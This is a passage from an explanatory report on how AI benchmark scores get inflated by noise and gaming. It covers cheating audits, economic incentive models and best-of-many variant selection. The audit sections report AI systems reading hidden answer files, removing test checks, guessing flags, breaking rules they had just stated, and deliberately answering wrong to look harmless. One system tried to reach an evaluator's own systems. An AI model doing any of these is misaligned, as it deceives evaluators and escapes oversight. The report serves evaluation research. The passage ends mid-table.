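S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. For System B, G is 62 − 50, or 12 points. If each score comes from a single run, G also includes the noise in both scores.

If a system reads a hidden file but does not use it in its submission, the score still reflects the system's own work and needs no correction. AISI would count the reading as cheating, though, if the rules prohibited it. Shao and colleagues included cases like this when they checked their audit tool, HackDetect, against human judgements, and the tool correctly did not flag them.

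In another case, a system finds the correct labels for some data and copies them into its submission, but the grader awards no marks. The run is evidence about the system's behaviour, but copying the labels does not raise its score.

In the reverse case, an empty answer receives credit, so the score is misleading even though the system exploited nothing. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, an empty submission produced a G of 1.00, the largest possible gap on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sum that makes up a score, this is a fixed test error, not a gaming gain. Because G can include both, an evaluator has to check the transcript to see whether the system did anything to cause the gap.

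An exploit can also look like ordinary good work. In one task that Shao and colleagues built as a probe, a system had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that restriction. The submitted code was valid and opened no forbidden file, so a reviewer would have to know how the generator worked to spot the shortcut.

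Shao and colleagues had suitable comparison scores for only five cases, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00. These cases show how large the effect can be but don't establish its typical size. The smallest gap was on Frontier Science, a set of research questions based on published papers. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The two groups may have differed in more than access to the paper, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap.

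### Cheating, memorised answers and narrow training

CAISI distinguishes finding an answer during a run from having learned it in training. A system with internet access can look up the solution to a task written after its training ended, so a new benchmark does not rule out cheating. A memorised answer requires no search and may leave no trace in the transcript. Three of the 53 Frontier Science transcripts that Shao and colleagues labelled by hand contained answers recalled without any tools. HackDetect flagged none of the three, because the audit did not cover memorisation.

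A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions by training the system narrowly on the kind of task the benchmark contains. For SWE-bench Verified, that could mean training on thousands of other bugs from the same Python projects. In an invented example, this raises the system's score from 50 to 62 on those projects but only from 50 to 52 on equally hard bugs from other projects.

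Whether narrow training counts as gaming depends on what the developer claims the score measures. All 12 points are real progress for a company that maintains those projects, but about 10 of them are a gaming gain if the developer presents the score as a measure of general coding ability.

The three practices also require different fixes. Deleting an exposed answer file stops systems from reading it but does nothing about memorised answers. New questions of the same kind remove the advantage of memorised answers, but a narrowly trained system will do well on those too. Exposing the advantage from narrow training requires questions that test the same broad ability in a different setting.

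Distortion can also lower a score. A system might deliberately answer questions about hacking incorrectly so that an evaluator judges it harmless, or a developer might train it to do so. If the system could score 60 but scores 40 this way, the distortion is −20 points. The wrong answers may look like ordinary mistakes in the transcript.

### How often evaluators have found cheating

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search for cheating in transcripts from CAISI's earlier evaluations. Three AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every reported success.

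Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks by reading a newer version of the code (0.1% of all transcripts), and that o4-mini had solved five by tailoring its code to the tests or removing checks (0.2%). Those five were about 1% of o4-mini's own attempts, and no other model succeeded this way. Successful gaming accounted for 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench.

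CAISI calls these figures lower bounds because its reviewers could have missed cases. The figures also exclude failed attempts at gaming, which were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the flag, the secret string that proves a puzzle solved. Some models guessed in most of their attempts at the puzzles, but none guessed correctly.

The security company Dreadnode also used Cybench and reported a far higher figure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. They excluded one model's results under one set of instructions because it took almost no actions, which left 1,495 transcripts. An AI judge read each transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious commands. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person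 settled any remaining disagreements.

Of the 1,518 transcripts, 506 came from attempts with no instruction against cheating. The models passed 210 of these attempts, and 78 of the passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Counting failures as well, the models tried to cheat in 33.0% of attempts, and 21 of the 22 models did so at least once.

The 78 cheated passes make up 15.4% of the 506 transcripts, which is the closest equivalent to CAISI's 0.3%. The remaining difference has several likely causes. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them dedicated web search tools. It also counted any search for a solution, or any query that named the competition, as cheating, even if the results weren't useful. Because this set of instructions did not prohibit searching, many of these cases are cheating by CAISI's definition but less clearly so by AISI's.

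An instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for solutions, lowered the rate of attempts to 18.6%. A sterner version, which listed prohibited actions and warned of monitoring, lowered it to 8.5%. In seven transcripts under the sterner version, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it. The instructions affected some methods more than others. Attempts involving web searches fell from 161 to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the test's files and infrastructure rose from 15 to 20.

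### A cheated pass is not always a false one

Kouremetis and colleagues define the solve rate as the share of tasks a model passes without any sign of cheating. Without an instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%. They attribute this 15-point difference entirely to cheating, but the difference probably overstates the gain from gaming, because models might have solved some of the tasks they cheated on honestly.

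Their own results suggest that the models could have solved many of these tasks without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles without the instruction, but only 8 passes were clean. With the milder instruction, it passed 20, all of them clean. GPT-5.4 went from 10 passes, 2 of them clean, to 11 passes, 9 of them clean. The finding that cheating inflated some scores fivefold is based on GPT-5.4 having only 2 clean passes out of 10, but its 9 clean passes with the milder instruction suggest that its honest score was much closer to 10 than to 2.

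The pattern holds across the 21 models with valid results under both conditions. Their cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, but their total passes fell only from 205 to 204, because clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Under the sterner instruction, all 22 models together passed cleanly on 34.4% of attempts, about 7 points below the original pass rate. If the audit caught nearly all the cheating, gaming probably raised the pass rate by no more than about 7 points on average, less than half the reported difference.

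This estimate is rough because each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a change of four puzzles or fewer for a single model. Clean passes rose by 12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 7 for GPT-5.4.

### Attempts under stated rules and planted temptations

AISI measured attempts to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests, which set out a scope and rules for each task. An AI monitor reviewed the transcripts, and AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that each of five models completed 475 runs. The Decoder gives the rates from AISI's chart:

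| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, GPT-5.4's rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Mythos Preview is about three times the standard error of that difference, which makes it harder to attribute to chance. If some runs repeated the same tasks, the true standard errors would be larger.

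These rates don't measure how much cheating inflated any score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results about a model's abilities, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. Attempts to cheat can still be dangerous. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert.

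CAISI, Dreadnode and AISI looked for cheating on tests of ability, whereas CheatBench is designed to measure cheating, so Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in its tasks. In one task, a system has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while data attached to the image points to a file with the reference coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not. The benchmark has ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing and board games. Nine count cheating attempts, and the tenth measures how far a system shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests. Phan and colleagues average the ten results with equal weight.

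The overall rates for nine systems ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Some tasks make cheating especially tempting because a system cannot pass them honestly. In one, the system must count about a thousand jigsaw pieces by eye, but the checker accepts only an unrelated number planted in a file. Such tasks show what a system does when honest work keeps failing, which could also happen on a hard real test. However, they probably produce more cheating than tasks the system can solve.

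CheatBench does not measure how much cheating adds to a score, and its mathematics tasks have no grader to check whether a proof is correct. A low cheating rate is limited evidence of honesty, because it shows only that the system did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The headline cheating figures for CAISI's benchmarks, AISI's benchmarks and CheatBench are shares of different things, so they don't show that cheating is rare on the first, fairly common on the second and very common on the third.

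| Audit | What it counts | Divided by | Opportunity to cheat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful solutions due to cheating | All transcripts for a benchmark | Accidental loopholes, some with no rule against them | At least 0.1% to 4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts | 475 runs for each model | Accidental loopholes, under stated rules | At least 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes that involved cheating | 210 passes by 22 models | Web search and public solutions, with no rule against them | 37.1% |
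| Phan and colleagues | Attempts, plus shifts towards the user's views | Average of ten equally weighted categories | Planted clues | 11.2% to 77.9% |

CAISI counts a case only if all three steps in the chain occur, including credit from the grader, while AISI and CheatBench count attempts to use a shortcut even if the grader gives no credit. The reported rate depends heavily on what is counted. In Dreadnode's 506 transcripts without an anti-cheating instruction, 33.0% of attempts involved cheating, but only 15.4% both involved cheating and passed. Cheating occurred in 37.1% of passes, and 95% of models cheated at least once.

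The choice of denominator has a similar effect on Frontier Science. Shao and colleagues audited 494 transcripts, all from runs that passed, and found misleading scores in 331 of them, or 67.0%. Those 331 cases are 34% of all 960 runs.

The audits also missed different amounts of cheating. HackDetect found 29 of the 38 hand-labelled Frontier Science transcripts in which a system had copied from the source paper. A higher rate from a different audit could therefore reflect more cheating, a broader definition or a more sensitive detector.

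Changing the harness can reverse the order of two systems on the same benchmark. Phan and colleagues ran several models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a general one, and averaged the results over the nine categories that use tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated less than GPT-6 Astra in the developers' harnesses (41.6% compared with 51.7%), but almost twice as much as Astra in the general one (96.6% compared with 49.2%). Overall rates also depend on how the categories are weighted. GPT-6 Sol had an overall rate of 72% but did not cheat at all in software engineering, so its overall rank would be of little use to someone buying a model for programming.

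METR likewise believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often systems cheat. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. There was enough cheating to make METR's three estimates of the model's ability differ more than twentyfold. In AISI's tests, the same model ranked second of five for cheating, slightly below GPT-5.4. The two results are compatible because the tasks, rules and harnesses were different.

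## How incentive theory separates noise from distortion

Economists have a model that puts the harm from gaming and the harm from noise on the same scale, whereas audits of cheating show how often systems take shortcuts. The model was built for a similar problem in the workplace, where an employer wants to pay for good work but sees only an imperfect measure of it, such as a salesperson's revenue or a class's test results. Luck affects the measure, and the measure may also reward the wrong activities. George Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterised performance measures by these two faults, which he called risk and distortion, and showed how each affects their use in incentive contracts.

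In AI evaluation, the measure is a test score and the worker is usually the developer, who decides what to train the system to do. The employer is whoever rewards the score, such as customers and investors.

### Baker's model

The worker can put effort into several activities. With two of them, the efforts are a = (a₁, a₂), and

value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g·a + ε = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + ε

Here f lists how much each activity adds to what the employer wants, g lists how much each raises the measure, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If g is a positive multiple of f, the measure rewards the activities in the right proportions and has no distortion. Otherwise f and g, drawn as arrows, point in different directions, and the angle θ between them shows how distorted the measure is.

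Effort costs the worker |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. Pay is a fixed sum plus a weight, *b*, times the measure. Uncertainty in pay is as bad for the worker as a certain loss of *rb*²σ²/2, where *r* is the worker's risk aversion.

The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort, b(g·a) − |a|²/2. The best choice is a = *b*g, so the worker puts effort into what raises the measure, regardless of what the employer values. The worker cannot change the noise, so it does not affect this choice.

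The employer then sets *b*. Substituting the worker's choice into value minus the costs of effort and risk gives

surplus = b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + rσ²)/2

This is largest when

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

and the surplus is then

(f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

If the employer could simply dictate the efforts, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of |f|²/2. Economists call this the first-best surplus. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the achievable surplus is the first-best one multiplied by two fractions:

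surplus = |f|²/2 × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

cos²θ is the share that remains after distortion, and the last fraction is the share that remains after noise. Averaging more measurements reduces σ², which appears only in the last fraction, so it cannot recover anything lost to distortion.

### What averaging recovers

Suppose a developer can improve a system's coding and mathematics, which are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). With *r* = 1, the first-best surplus is 1. One test covers both skills but is noisy, while another measures coding perfectly but leaves out mathematics.

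| Test | g | σ² | Best weight | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills, one measurement | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both skills, average of four | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding only, one measurement | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coding only, average of four | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With one measurement each, the tests are equally good. Averaging four independent measurements divides the noise variance by four and raises the first test to 0.8, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.99. The coding test stays at 0.5 because the developer neglects mathematics no matter how precisely the test measures coding.

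The coding test is distorted because it omits something valuable, but a test can also be distorted because it rewards something worthless, such as memorising its questions. Let f = (√2, 0) and g = (√2, √2), which keeps the first-best surplus at 1. Only the first activity, real improvement, has value, but memorising raises the score just as effectively. The angle is again 45 degrees and the best possible surplus 0.5, but the best weight is now only 0.5, even though the test has no noise. At that weight, the developer spends as much effort on memorising as on real improvement, and half the rise in the score is a gaming gain.

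A higher weight makes matters worse. At a weight of 1, the developer does the ideal amount of real work, which is worth 1 after its costs, but memorising costs 1, so the surplus is zero. A precise score may therefore deserve little weight, which is one of the puzzles Baker used the model to explain.

Budde points out that the angle is an incomplete guide, because how far a measure distorts a worker's efforts also depends on how working on one activity affects the difficulty of another. In his example, working on one activity makes the other easier. If coding and mathematics were related in the same way, the coding test would preserve three-quarters of the first-best surplus instead of half, because a developer who trained for coding would find it easier to improve mathematics as well. The harm from a narrow test therefore depends partly on how much training in one skill helps with others.

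### How well the model fits AI developers

A developer fits the worker's role fairly well because it divides a limited budget among activities, knows more than the evaluator about what each one costs, and gains from a higher score. An AI system fits less well. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a system can come to pursue the measure instead of the value, as the worker does. But nobody pays a system for its score on a published test, so the incentive model does not explain why a system opens an answer file in one run and leaves it alone in the next.

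Another difference is that an employer chooses the weight *b*, whereas evaluators rarely decide how much a score is worth to a developer. Customers, investors and regulators set that weight between them, and none of them has to consider the memorising it encourages. Evaluators can therefore use the best weight in Baker's formula to judge the rewards that developers face, but they can seldom make those rewards match it.

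The tie in the table depends on the choice of *r* = 1, and risk aversion is the least certain part of the comparison. A small company whose next funding round depends on one launch may fear an unlucky score more than a large company with many products and diversified investors. If a developer is indifferent to risk, *r* is zero and the noise term disappears from the formula. The noisy test of both skills then yields the full surplus of 1 from a single measurement, while the coding test still yields 0.5.

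Even for ordinary employees, the evidence for the risk term is weak. The formula implies that employers should tie pay less closely to results when results are more uncertain. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds that earlier research had not shown a convincing relationship between uncertainty and performance pay, and that in a range of occupations pay depends more on performance where uncertainty is greater.

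Noise still does harm when developers do not mind it, because it misleads the people who read the scores. Baker's employer uses the measure only to set pay, whereas a buyer uses a test score to choose between systems. If one system is truly two points better than another and the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, a buyer who picks the higher score will choose the worse system about 26% of the time. Averaging four independent measurements lowers the risk to about 10%. A full account of noise would have to include this harm, which depends on what the buyer loses by choosing wrongly, not on the developer's attitude to risk.

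Some developers may welcome noise. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies a worker who can add noise to the results at no cost without changing their average. To deter this, the employer must offer a contract in which each further unit of output is worth no more to the worker than the last. A leaderboard on which only first place attracts attention encourages it. The developer of the fifth-best system loses little from an unlucky score and gains a great deal from a lucky one, so it has reason to prefer a noisy test, or to try many variants and publish the best.

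*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) models markets that use a metric to match participants with opportunities. In this model, gaming can improve the matches, and removing every flaw from the metric can make the matches worse, depending on how prizes increase with rank.

### Informative until rewarded

Pupils' standardised test scores can seem informative when a school system does not use them to pay teachers. Once it does, teachers can raise the scores by teaching to the test, without improving what the school cares about. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) takes this example from Baker, who used a model to explain why measures that seem informative degrade.

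Before anyone rewards high test scores, pupils who have learned more mostly score higher. Once there is a reward, scores also depend on how much effort teachers direct to whatever raises them. A correlation between scores and learning in data from before the reward doesn't reflect this effort. Similarly, a benchmark may have tracked the usefulness of AI systems closely when few developers were training for it, but an evaluator cannot assume that it will continue to do so once sales depend on it.

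Offering no prize for a test does not fully protect it from gaming. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good results suggest talent and can bring a later pay rise or better classes. Scores on an academic benchmark with no prize can similarly affect a developer's reputation.

In their model, distortion can also be useful. If reputation already draws too much effort towards one kind of quality, rewarding performance on a measure that favours other kinds can restore the balance. For example, if a chatbot already attracts customers by making a fluent first impression, a benchmark that ignores fluency might lead to better products than one that includes it.

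### When some developers are better at gaming than others

Baker's model has a single worker, so it leaves out a problem that arises when people compare several. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) assume that people differ in their *natural action* and their *gaming ability*. The natural action is what a person would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and gaming ability reflects how easily the person can raise the action above that level. An observer sees only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

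For an AI test, the natural action corresponds to the honest score. Besides skill, gaming ability includes how much someone stands to gain and how willing they are to cheat, according to Frankel and Kartik's slides for a later paper, *Improving Information*.

In a hypothetical example, honest scores vary across developers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The points each developer gains by gaming equal its gaming ability times the stakes. Gaming ability has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to the honest score.

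| Stakes | Standard deviation of gaming gains | Share of score variance due to honest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 20% |

Rerunning the test leaves the shares unchanged because none of this variance is noise. As with contamination, the gains distort the ranking only because they differ between developers.

Frankel and Kartik also conclude that showing the same actions to more observers can leave the original observers less well informed, because the added attention raises the stakes. An obscure benchmark may therefore become less useful to the researchers who rely on it once investors begin to follow it.

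Their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), asks how a decision-maker should respond and recommends a commitment to rely on the data less than seems justified. A small calculation shows why. Let honest ability and gaming ability be independent, each with a variance of 1 and an average of zero. A regulator estimates ability as *w* times the score, and developers, who know this, add *w* times their gaming ability to the score. The average squared error of the estimate is

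(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term comes from giving too little credit for ability, and the second from giving credit for gaming.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0: ignore the score | 1.00 |
| 1: take the score at face value | 1.00 |
| 0.68: the best response to the gaming that this weight causes | 0.32 |
| 0.59: the best weight to commit to in advance | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. At a weight of zero, nobody games the score and it reflects ability perfectly, but the regulator doesn't use it. A regulator who has promised a weight of 0.59 will be tempted to switch to 0.74 once the scores are in, because that would then give a more accurate estimate. If developers expect the switch, they game more, so the lower weight helps only if they believe the promise. A regulator could publish a binding rule, but thousands of separate buyers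 have no way to commit jointly.

Higher stakes can make test scores more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university, even though they showed a wider gap between richer and poorer students. The wider gap is consistent with wealthy students preparing for the test.

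The muddling theory allows for this if people who prepare well for a test also tend to do well afterwards. Students may also have tried harder when the result mattered, which would make the low-stakes scores a poor record of what they knew. For AI, the effect depends on the kind of gaming. A developer that trains skilfully for a benchmark may also be good at training in general, which would make its higher score a useful sign. A high score that comes from copying answers out of an exposed file is much weaker evidence of anything a customer wants.

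### Hiding the weights

An evaluator can sometimes reduce distortion by accepting more randomness. Suppose the evaluator can test either coding or mathematics, but not both, and tosses a coin to choose after the developer has finished training. In Baker's model, the developer works equally on both skills, because each is equally likely to be tested and effort gets harder as it concentrates on one. If the reward per point also doubles, the surplus rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1. The coin toss doesn't make the score uncertain, since the system is equally good at both skills.

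This works so well because the developer's costs already favour spreading its effort. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a harder case. They trace the idea of deliberate opacity to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to study everything if they could not know what the examiners would ask. In a modern example of what opacity might prevent, some American law schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise the median admission scores used in a magazine's published ranking formula.

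In their model, an employer wants balanced work on two tasks. One task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which. Effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, so the worker has no reason of their own to do both. If the employer publishes equal weights, the worker does only the easier task. Paying more for the harder task would restore the balance, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts also fails, because each kind of worker prefers the contract designed for the other kind, which pays more for the task they find easier.

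The opaque alternative is a coin toss between two pay formulas. One pays a rate β for the first task and a lower rate *k*β for the second, and the other reverses the rates. The difference in pay between heads and tails is

β(1 − k)(x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured results on the two tasks. If the results are equal, the coin toss has no effect on pay. A worker who dislikes risk can therefore buy insurance by balancing the work. A worker who is indifferent to risk considers only the average rate, which is the same for both tasks, and still does only the cheaper one.

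Opacity imposes extra risk on the worker, and the employer has to compensate the worker for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better if the worker's risk aversion is too weak to make them work on both tasks, if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the employer does not value balance enough. In their setting, the opaque scheme beats every transparent one when, for instance, the worker finds the tasks almost equally hard, or when the worker is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.

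Risk aversion is the reason randomness can improve behaviour here, whereas in Baker's model it makes noise expensive. An organisation that ranks AI systems by a combination of coding and safety scores might keep the weights secret to improve developers' behaviour in this way. But secret weights with the same average as public ones would change little if large developers care mainly about their expected ranking and can easily substitute effort on coding for effort on safety.

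### Drawing tasks from a private pool

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, reach a result more favourable to secrecy without relying on risk aversion. They consider an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, while the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best response is to train only for those, even if no test question leaks, because it gets no reward for improving on other tasks.

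Now suppose the evaluator keeps its pool of tasks private and draws one at random after the developer has chosen its model. The developer doesn't know the pool, so it trains for every task it thinks the pool might contain, in proportion to how likely each seems. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. For example, a developer that knows of a safety problem might work on it in case the test covers it.

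Truong's mechanism depends on the developer's uncertainty about the pool; a random draw alone would not be enough. If the developer knew the pool exactly, the expected score from a random draw would equal the average over the whole pool, and a risk-neutral developer would train as if the evaluator had published the pool. Truong's mechanism changes what the developer expects the test to reward, whereas the coin toss in Ederer's model leaves the average reward unchanged.

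Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the distance between the distribution of tasks the developer expects on the test and the distribution society needs. B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any task. The distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of tasks. The result is reassuring only if the developer expects a test close to what society needs. A developer that expects a narrow test will train narrowly, even if the private pool is broad.

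A score from one random task would be far too noisy to publish. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round, the variance falls roughly as σ²/k, where σ² is now the variance of a model's score from task to task and the pool is much larger than *k*. But each round also reveals tasks to the developer. After *t* rounds it has seen kt of them and can increasingly predict what the evaluator will ask. The loss can then be as large as

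4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks in the whole universe that matters.

The loss can never exceed B, because two models that differ by at most B on every task also differ by at most B on average. The formula passes B once kt reaches a third of |F|, so the bound is informative only before then. The following figures are for a universe of 3,000 tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points across a model's task scores.

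| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Upper limit on the loss after 5 rounds | Rounds until the bound says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | 0.07B | 100 |
| 40 | 3.2 points | 0.25B | 25 |
| 160 | 1.6 points | 0.84B | 7 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, but the guarantee also runs out about four times as fast. The actual loss could be much smaller than the upper limit. But the proof assumes a developer that knows every task in the universe and starts with the right idea of what matters, so a less informed developer could do worse from the first round.

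### Renewing the pool

The evaluator can counter the leakage by finding out what its tests miss and adding tasks that cover it. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for these gaps through reports of failures in use, audits of coverage, and checks on whether different subsets of tasks rank the models differently. Adding new questions of the kind already in the tests would not be enough, since they do not stop narrow training.

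They tested this with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. From the results of 48 AI test-takers on 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills. They then created a set of 400 tasks and gave the simulated evaluator only the 90 that involved none of four hidden skills. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew steadily, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of its task distribution towards discovered gaps in each round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator drew many tasks and corrected slowly. Many benchmarks are close to this case by default, because their content is all public and rarely changes.

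The simulation supports the direction of the trade-off more than any particular setting. Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks, which is approximately σ√(ρ|F|) when the correction rate ρ is high enough. For the universe of 3,000 tasks above, with a correction rate of 10% and scores written as fractions from 0 to 1, the exact version gives three or four tasks per round. The standard error would then be 10 points or more, which is too large for all but a few leaderboards. If the same scores run from 0 to 100, the formula gives as many tasks as possible. The result depends on the scale because the formula adds variance to loss and weights one unit of each equally. An evaluator would first have to decide how much coverage to give up for a given gain in precision.

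Practical limits may matter more than the formula. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a well-known benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. At that pace, a private pool may become predictable faster than its owner can renew it.

Private tests can also misdirect effort. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models played some of the strategic actors, and systems varied in six areas such as reasoning, coding and safety. Switching from public benchmarks to ones with private holdouts, meaning tasks withheld from developers, narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks. It widened the gap on a few, depending on which abilities the new weighting favoured. A stylised simulation cannot show how often this would happen in a real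 market, but it shows that secrecy fails to help when the hidden tasks reward the wrong abilities.

Outsiders also find such a mistake harder to notice, because they cannot inspect the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep current test questions secret but disclose their procedures, which improves accountability without exposing the questions. Under Truong's model, even this involves a tradeoff, because a detailed account of how an evaluator selects its tasks lets critics check the coverage but also lets developers predict which kinds of task to expect.

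## Cases that combine luck and gaming

Chance and somebody's choice both contribute to many changes in a score, which makes them harder to classify than clear cases of noise, such as a crashed server, or of gaming, such as a copied answer file. For example, a developer may test many variants of a model and publish the luckiest, or a system that cannot solve a problem may guess the answer correctly. In such cases it helps to ask separately what the system controls, what the developer controls and what depends on chance.

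### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer tests K equally good variants of a model once each and publishes only the highest score. If the noise follows a bell curve, the score of variant *k* is μ + σZₖ. Here μ is the average score that all the variants share, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Zₖ is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variant with the luckiest draw gets the highest score, so the published score is on average

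E[best score] = μ + σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

The second term, the inflation, is σ times the average value of the largest of K draws. The largest draw falls below a value *z* with probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below *z*.

| Variants tested (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

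System A from the earlier example has an honest score of 60 and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If its developer ran the test 27 times and published the best result, that result would be about 70, well above System B's 62. B would gain almost nothing from the same trick, because its score hardly varies.

The variants do not control their luck, but the developer's choice turns it into a gaming gain.

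*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of testing on the voting site Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. The Arena let developers withhold the scores of variants they did not release.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they measured the effect with models from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is luck, but a developer that published only the higher score would have benefited from it.

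Arena scores use the Elo scale, on which a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. Messing estimated the inflation from 27 variants by resampling 4,676 Arena matches, a median of 163 per model. The second column shows the estimates projected to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard.

| Who judges the answers | Inflation at about 163 matches per model | Inflation at 3,464 votes per model |
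|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three AI judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of votes when the voters are human, but most of it remains with a single AI judge, because extra matches do not average out the effect of the choice of judge and wording.

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, both object that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores. The objection is fair because the inflation is proportional to the assumed spread, σ. LMArena, which runs the Arena, puts the gain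 at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing's figure for human voters implies about 12 points under those conditions.

### What a fresh test removes

If the variants are equally good, retesting the chosen one removes the inflation. It won because the noise in its first score was high. The noise in its second score is independent and averages zero, so the expected score on the retest is μ.

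Real variants usually differ in their long-run scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of τ, scores from a single test have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of K variants leads the average by that standard deviation times the factor in the table. On a fresh test, the best variant keeps a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its lead. The following figures are for 27 variants and a σ of 5 Elo, roughly the noise behind Messing's 10-point estimate.

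| Standard deviation of long-run scores | Lead of the best variant over the average | Remains on a fresh test | Disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
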